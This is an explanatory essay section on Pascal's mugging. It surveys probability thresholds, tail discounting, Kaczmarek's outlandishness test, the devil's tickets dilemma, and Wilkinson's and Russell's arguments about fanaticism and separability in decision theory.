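Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends a version of this, named it Nicolausian discounting. The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die within a day. That is too high for most purposes because, as the forum post "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" points out, people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks and take steps to prevent them.

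A threshold of one in a billion would suit the listener well. In the earlier example with three explanations for a burning sky, the probability of the mugger's full claim began at one in 10^15 and rose to one in a million when the sky caught fire. The listener would keep the money at first and pay after the miracle, as most people would want to. They would still think the claim almost certainly false when they paid. The threshold doesn't require them to raise or lower their prior, since any prior between one in 10^20 and one in a billion allows them to refuse now and be persuaded later.

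People who refuse to pay only need to ignore the claim when deciding what to do. If they also believed its probability was zero, no evidence could raise it. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, warn that leaving out improbable theories can seriously distort Bayesian reasoning.

Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, because nobody can work out probabilities to endless decimal places and any rule for making decisions therefore has to allow for small errors. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with probability zero. If that rule allows for small errors, we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule must allow for errors too, so if we may ignore anything below some small probability, we may also ignore anything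 below twice that probability, then three times, and so on until we may ignore everything.

Smith's preferred version wouldn't help the listener anyway. When a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, Smith sets the threshold for ignoring an outcome below the probability of the least likely one. If the listener considers just two possibilities, that the mugger is telling the truth and that the mugger is lying, neither is negligible.

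Monton's main argument is that we only live once. Maximising expected value is a good policy over a very long run of similar choices, because the average result approaches the expected one. But nobody will meet 10^20 muggers, so a listener with a credence of one in 10^20 will almost certainly lose five dollars each time. Wilkinson thinks this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. But how well the whole world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and across enough of those choices even very unlikely gains occur.

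Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that it is never rational to ignore a probability, however small. As Kaczmarek summarises the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, people who ignore small probabilities will turn down long shots worth taking and accept great risks for almost no reward. For example, someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion should, by that rule, press a button that pays a penny and has one chance in ten billion of killing a million people. If ten billion people follow the same rule and each press such a button once, the chance that at least one press kills a million people is about 63 percent.

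A single risk can also be divided into parts small enough to ignore. A person who steps off a high cliff will hit the ground within ten seconds, or ten billion nanoseconds. If every nanosecond is equally likely to be the fatal one, each has a probability of one in ten billion, and a threshold above that would let the person ignore them all. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that using a threshold either means ignoring risks as serious as a person's sure death or is impossible for people with limited information.

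Beckstead and Thomas fix the second problem with a method called tail discounting. The listener ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the worst ones, up to a combined probability of one in a billion, and does the same with the best. The listener then chooses based on the remaining outcomes and uses the extremes only to break ties. Deaths at different nanoseconds are now counted together, and the listener can still ignore the mugger.

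But the line is still very sharp. A listener whose credence is just under one in a billion wouldn't give up five dollars to prevent a googolplex tortures, but should give up everything they own if their credence rises just above that. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states don't care whether a small risk becomes much smaller or the bad outcome becomes much worse. They also won't bet on an excluded state at any odds. So a listener who gives the mugger's claim one chance in two billion should turn down a free lottery ticket that pays only if the claim is true, unless they use excluded states to break ties.

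Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore either still requires us to pursue tiny chances of vast payoffs or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The dilemma remains even if the threshold varies with the context.

To apply a threshold, the listener also has to know whether the claim's probability is below it. In the forum post *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) builds on the point by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg that the chance that an argument is flawed can be much larger than the tiny probability it gives. Chappell concludes that people thinking about the long-term future should rule high stakes in rather than out. He is discussing chances like 1 percent, far above any threshold that would suit the mugger's listener. But a listener who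 has calculated a credence of one in 10^15, and thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is badly wrong, can't be sure that the claim's probability is below one in a billion.

### Snow in Los Angeles

Kaczmarek thinks the size of the probability is the wrong thing to look at. Consider two offers, each costing only some pocket change:

- *Mugger.* A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
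- *Moonshot.* A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would still accept the second and refuse the first, and expects many people to do the same. A probability threshold can't explain this if the probabilities are comparable. The difference is that snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, while a spell that works across dimensions would overturn it.

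The first attempt to turn this into a rule measures how far each outcome lies from a person's model of the world and lets them ignore distant ones. The rule can give bad results when the person is unsure which model is right. Suppose two models with a credence of 49 percent each predict opposite outcomes, and a third, with 2 percent, predicts something in between. Each likely outcome is very distant according to the other likely model, so its average distance is about 102. The middle outcome is moderately distant according to both likely models, and its average is about 98. With a cutoff of 100, the person could ignore the two likely outcomes and base their decision entirely on the one they consider least likely.

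Kaczmarek therefore changes the test. People may ignore an outcome as outlandish if it happens only in models that together receive a tiny share of their credence. Snow is not outlandish, even when it is rare, because it happens in weather models that people trust, whereas they scarcely believe any model that allows the spell. The listener can give the mugger's claim any credence at all and still refuse, however large the number.

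The test gives a sensible answer in the case of Yudkowsky's physicist, who had to reject well-supported equations about dark energy because so many lives depended on them. With good data, physicists would trust the equations as a model, so the consequences would no longer be outlandish and the physicist would have to take them seriously.

The test's implications are less clear once the sky has opened. Kaczmarek grants that seeing a man save people by magic would force anyone to scrap their best understanding of the world. In the earlier example, the probability that beings with real powers exist is still only about one in 1,000 after the sky burns, but their existence is almost certain once the planets have moved and observatories have confirmed it. The listener can then no longer dismiss such beings as outlandish. But the full claim still has a credence of only one in 1,000, because more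 modest powers would explain the events equally well.

The answer now depends on how the listener divides up their models. If an outer world with room for a googolplex victims counts as a separate model, it has one chance in 1,000, and Kaczmarek doesn't say whether that is small enough to ignore. If the size of the outer world is a detail within a model that the listener accepts, the googolplex victims are improbable but not outlandish, like snow in Los Angeles, and the listener has to pay. Either way, strong enough evidence changes what the listener may ignore, but the rule doesn't specify when evidence is strong enough.

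Kaczmarek also admits a difficulty with allowing people to ignore outlandish outcomes without requiring it. Suppose someone receives two equally improbable outlandish offers, and the first promises twice as much as the second. They could ignore the first and take the second, which makes no sense. Requiring everyone to ignore such outcomes would solve this, but Kaczmarek is reluctant to call somebody irrational for taking a chance on magic.

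Martin Smith reached a similar view independently. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, he replaces probability with what he calls normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an event would be. On his view, an abnormal event calls for an explanation, while a merely improbable one may not. Nobody needs to explain why ticket number 4,817,203 won a lottery, but people would want an explanation if the same person won every week. If a mugger really controlled a googolplex lives, that would require a great deal of explanation. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith's theory would also let people ignore the snow in *Moonshot*.

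Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raise three objections to this theory, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Others object that risks add up. If a factory has a million machines, a breakdown in any particular one might call for an explanation, even though it is nearly certain that some machine will break down. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026), Smith argues that a different interpretation of the theory, especially of what counts as maximal risk, can partly avoid this kind of criticism.

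### The devil's tickets

All these ways of refusing share a problem, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and the devil offers a hundred years with probability 0.999^2. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent.

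| Exchanges made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | One in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | One in 5 × 10^21 |

After 50,000 exchanges you die that night, as you should have expected. Every exchange looked like an excellent deal, but the whole series looks insane. You can respond in three ways. A *reckless* person takes the last ticket over the first. A *timid* person refuses some exchange, even though it offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk. Someone who thinks each ticket is better than the one before it, but still prefers the first to the last, has to deny that "better than" is transitive.

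The same argument can be made about torture. Ten people facing torture with probability 0.999 seems worse than one person facing it for certain, a hundred people at 0.999^2 seems worse again, and so on. After about 46,000 steps, the probability has fallen to one in 10^20 and there are about 10^46,000 potential victims. If every step makes things worse, that prospect is worse than the certain torture of one person, and a googolplex victims at the same odds are worse still. The listener should then give up far more than five dollars to avoid it.

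Someone who refuses to pay must therefore stop at a particular step. With the capped formula, this happens between 10^15 and 10^16 victims, because the badness grows by less than the tenth of a percent needed to make up for the lower probability. With a threshold of one in a billion, it happens at step 20,713. The listener should then give up everything to avoid the danger at the step before, but shouldn't pay five dollars to avoid the next one, which has ten times as many victims.

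Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge the seemingly reasonable idea of guarding a large payoff against even a slight extra risk. The raffle has one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives. A new version would save 10,000 lives, except for a 1 percent failure rate, and even a failure would still save 999. The new raffle is clearly better. The next saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand improvements, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives or, if it fails, none. Each improvement risks only one life for an almost certain tenfold gain, so the last raffle should be better than the first, but a timid theory must sometimes prefer the first.

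Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that on every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values, some gamble is better than each of its possible prizes, as in the St Petersburg game. A reckless person would swap any prize from one such gamble for a chance to play another. They would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, so a mugger whose finite promises failed could promise an infinite reward instead.

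The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests refusing to choose among the three responses. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that formal decision theories are models of rational choice that stop working when values are huge, much as physical theories stop working outside their intended range. He thinks it is reasonable to ignore a decision theory's recommendations when the probability is below some vague threshold.

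In the comments, Richard Chappell objects that informality doesn't help, because anyone disposed to choose in every one of these cases, with or without a theory, is timid, reckless or intransitive. Schwitzgebel answers that nobody has to commit themselves in advance. He says a real offer from the devil would upset his picture of the world so much that he can't say now which choice would be reasonable. Yudkowsky's listener similarly won't name a better prior until the sky has opened.

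### Why paying may be the lesser evil

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, and defends it without relying on expected value theory. He thinks the intuition against it deserves little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many participants considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

A person could stop partway through a series like the devil's tickets, so he doesn't rest his case on one and next argues from scale. Suppose you would rather see one person tortured for certain than accept one chance in 1,000 that 2,000 people are. Multiplying both numbers of victims by the same amount shouldn't change this preference. But if both are multiplied by 10^15, the capped listener prefers the gamble, because 10^15 certain victims are almost as bad as anything can be, while the gamble has only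 a thousandth of the maximum badness. Threshold views can avoid this reversal, but then, as with the devil's tickets, an imperceptible difference in probability outweighs any difference in the number of people.

Wilkinson's strongest argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. Imagine a listener who would refuse the mugger whenever they knew exactly how much suffering the past contained, but who is in fact very uncertain and considers extreme amounts fairly probable. Losing five dollars makes the world slightly worse, while refusing leaves a small chance that it becomes enormously worse. If the uncertainty about the past is wide enough to outweigh the effect of the five dollars, paying is at least as likely as refusing to keep the world's total value above any given level, and more likely for some levels. Paying then stochastically dominates refusing,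 and hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a dominated option.

So the listener should pay. Yet they know that if they spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned the truth, they would go back to refusing, whatever the truth was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

The uncertainty has to be enormous. For a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very fat tails, a width equal to the loss divided by the credence is enough. If the loss is five dollars and the credence is one in 10^20, that width is 5 × 10^20 dollars, which is equivalent to the badness of torturing fifty trillion people. Nobody is that unsure about one ancient civilisation, but they might be that unsure about the rest of the universe.

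The same mathematics can support a modest kind of refusal. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that rationality forbids only dominated options. Because people are uncertain how much value the universe contains, ordinary choices with a higher expected value often dominate their alternatives, so people must still take them. Dominance is much harder to achieve when the advantage depends on a minuscule chance of a vast payoff. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks the requirement holds at least down to probabilities of about one in a billion, and probably a lot lower. A listener who assigns the threat a probability of one in a million after the sky has burned would probably have to pay. At some much lower probability, paying and refusing would both be reasonable.

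### A principle too strong for both sides

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, accepts neither Wilkinson's argument nor the one from distant galaxies. The second argument relies on a principle called separability: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both come with the same additional prospect in a distant galaxy. Separability leads to a contradiction when combined with stochastic dominance, assuming that only the number of happy lives matters, even though it sounds undeniable.

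To see why, imagine a lottery, W, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates two happy lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, depend on W's result and on the toss of a separate bonus coin. X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice the number W creates if it lands tails. Y is the same as X but with heads and tails swapped.

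| Bonus coin | First heads | W | X | Y | W + W | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Toss 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Toss 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Toss 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Toss 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

X has a half chance of one life, a quarter chance of three and an eighth chance of seven. W has the same chances of two, four and eight, so W is better than X and, for the same reason, better than Y. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land.

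If separability is restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, the contradiction disappears and the argument for fanaticism works again. But the argument is then much less persuasive, because the reason for believing the restricted principle was that the general one seemed obvious. Wilkinson's argument has the same problem. It assumes that an option can't be better overall if it wouldn't be better under any possible answer to some question, such as what happened in the Indus Valley. Without restrictions, that assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Russell finds every consistent position very strange and doesn't know which is true.

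Russell gives an example in which happy lives have diminishing value, so that no number of them is worth more than a fixed amount, and events in the distant past never affect which choice is better. He shows that there is then no limit to how bad an outcome can be. Each step downwards must matter more than the last, so any chance of a bad outcome, however small, can outweigh a certain loss if the outcome is bad enough. Someone with these values could refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days, but would have to pay a mugger who threatens torture.

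When values have no limit, comparisons of expected value can fail, as separability does. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly leaves the expected value of humanity's future undefined. If so, a person who adds up value impartially and relies on expected value alone could never say that one real option is better than another, whether or not a mugger is involved.

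A listener who can't decide between these theories may have to pay the five dollars too. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people treat uncertainty about moral theories like other uncertainty, by weighing expected utilities, then any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless. A listener who is 99.9 percent sure that badness has a cap still has one chance in 1,000 that it doesn't, and a googolplex divided by 1,000 is practically a googolplex. They could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most probable, but then someone who gave the capped theory 51 percent would keep five dollars despite a 49 percent chance that refusing was a moral catastrophe.
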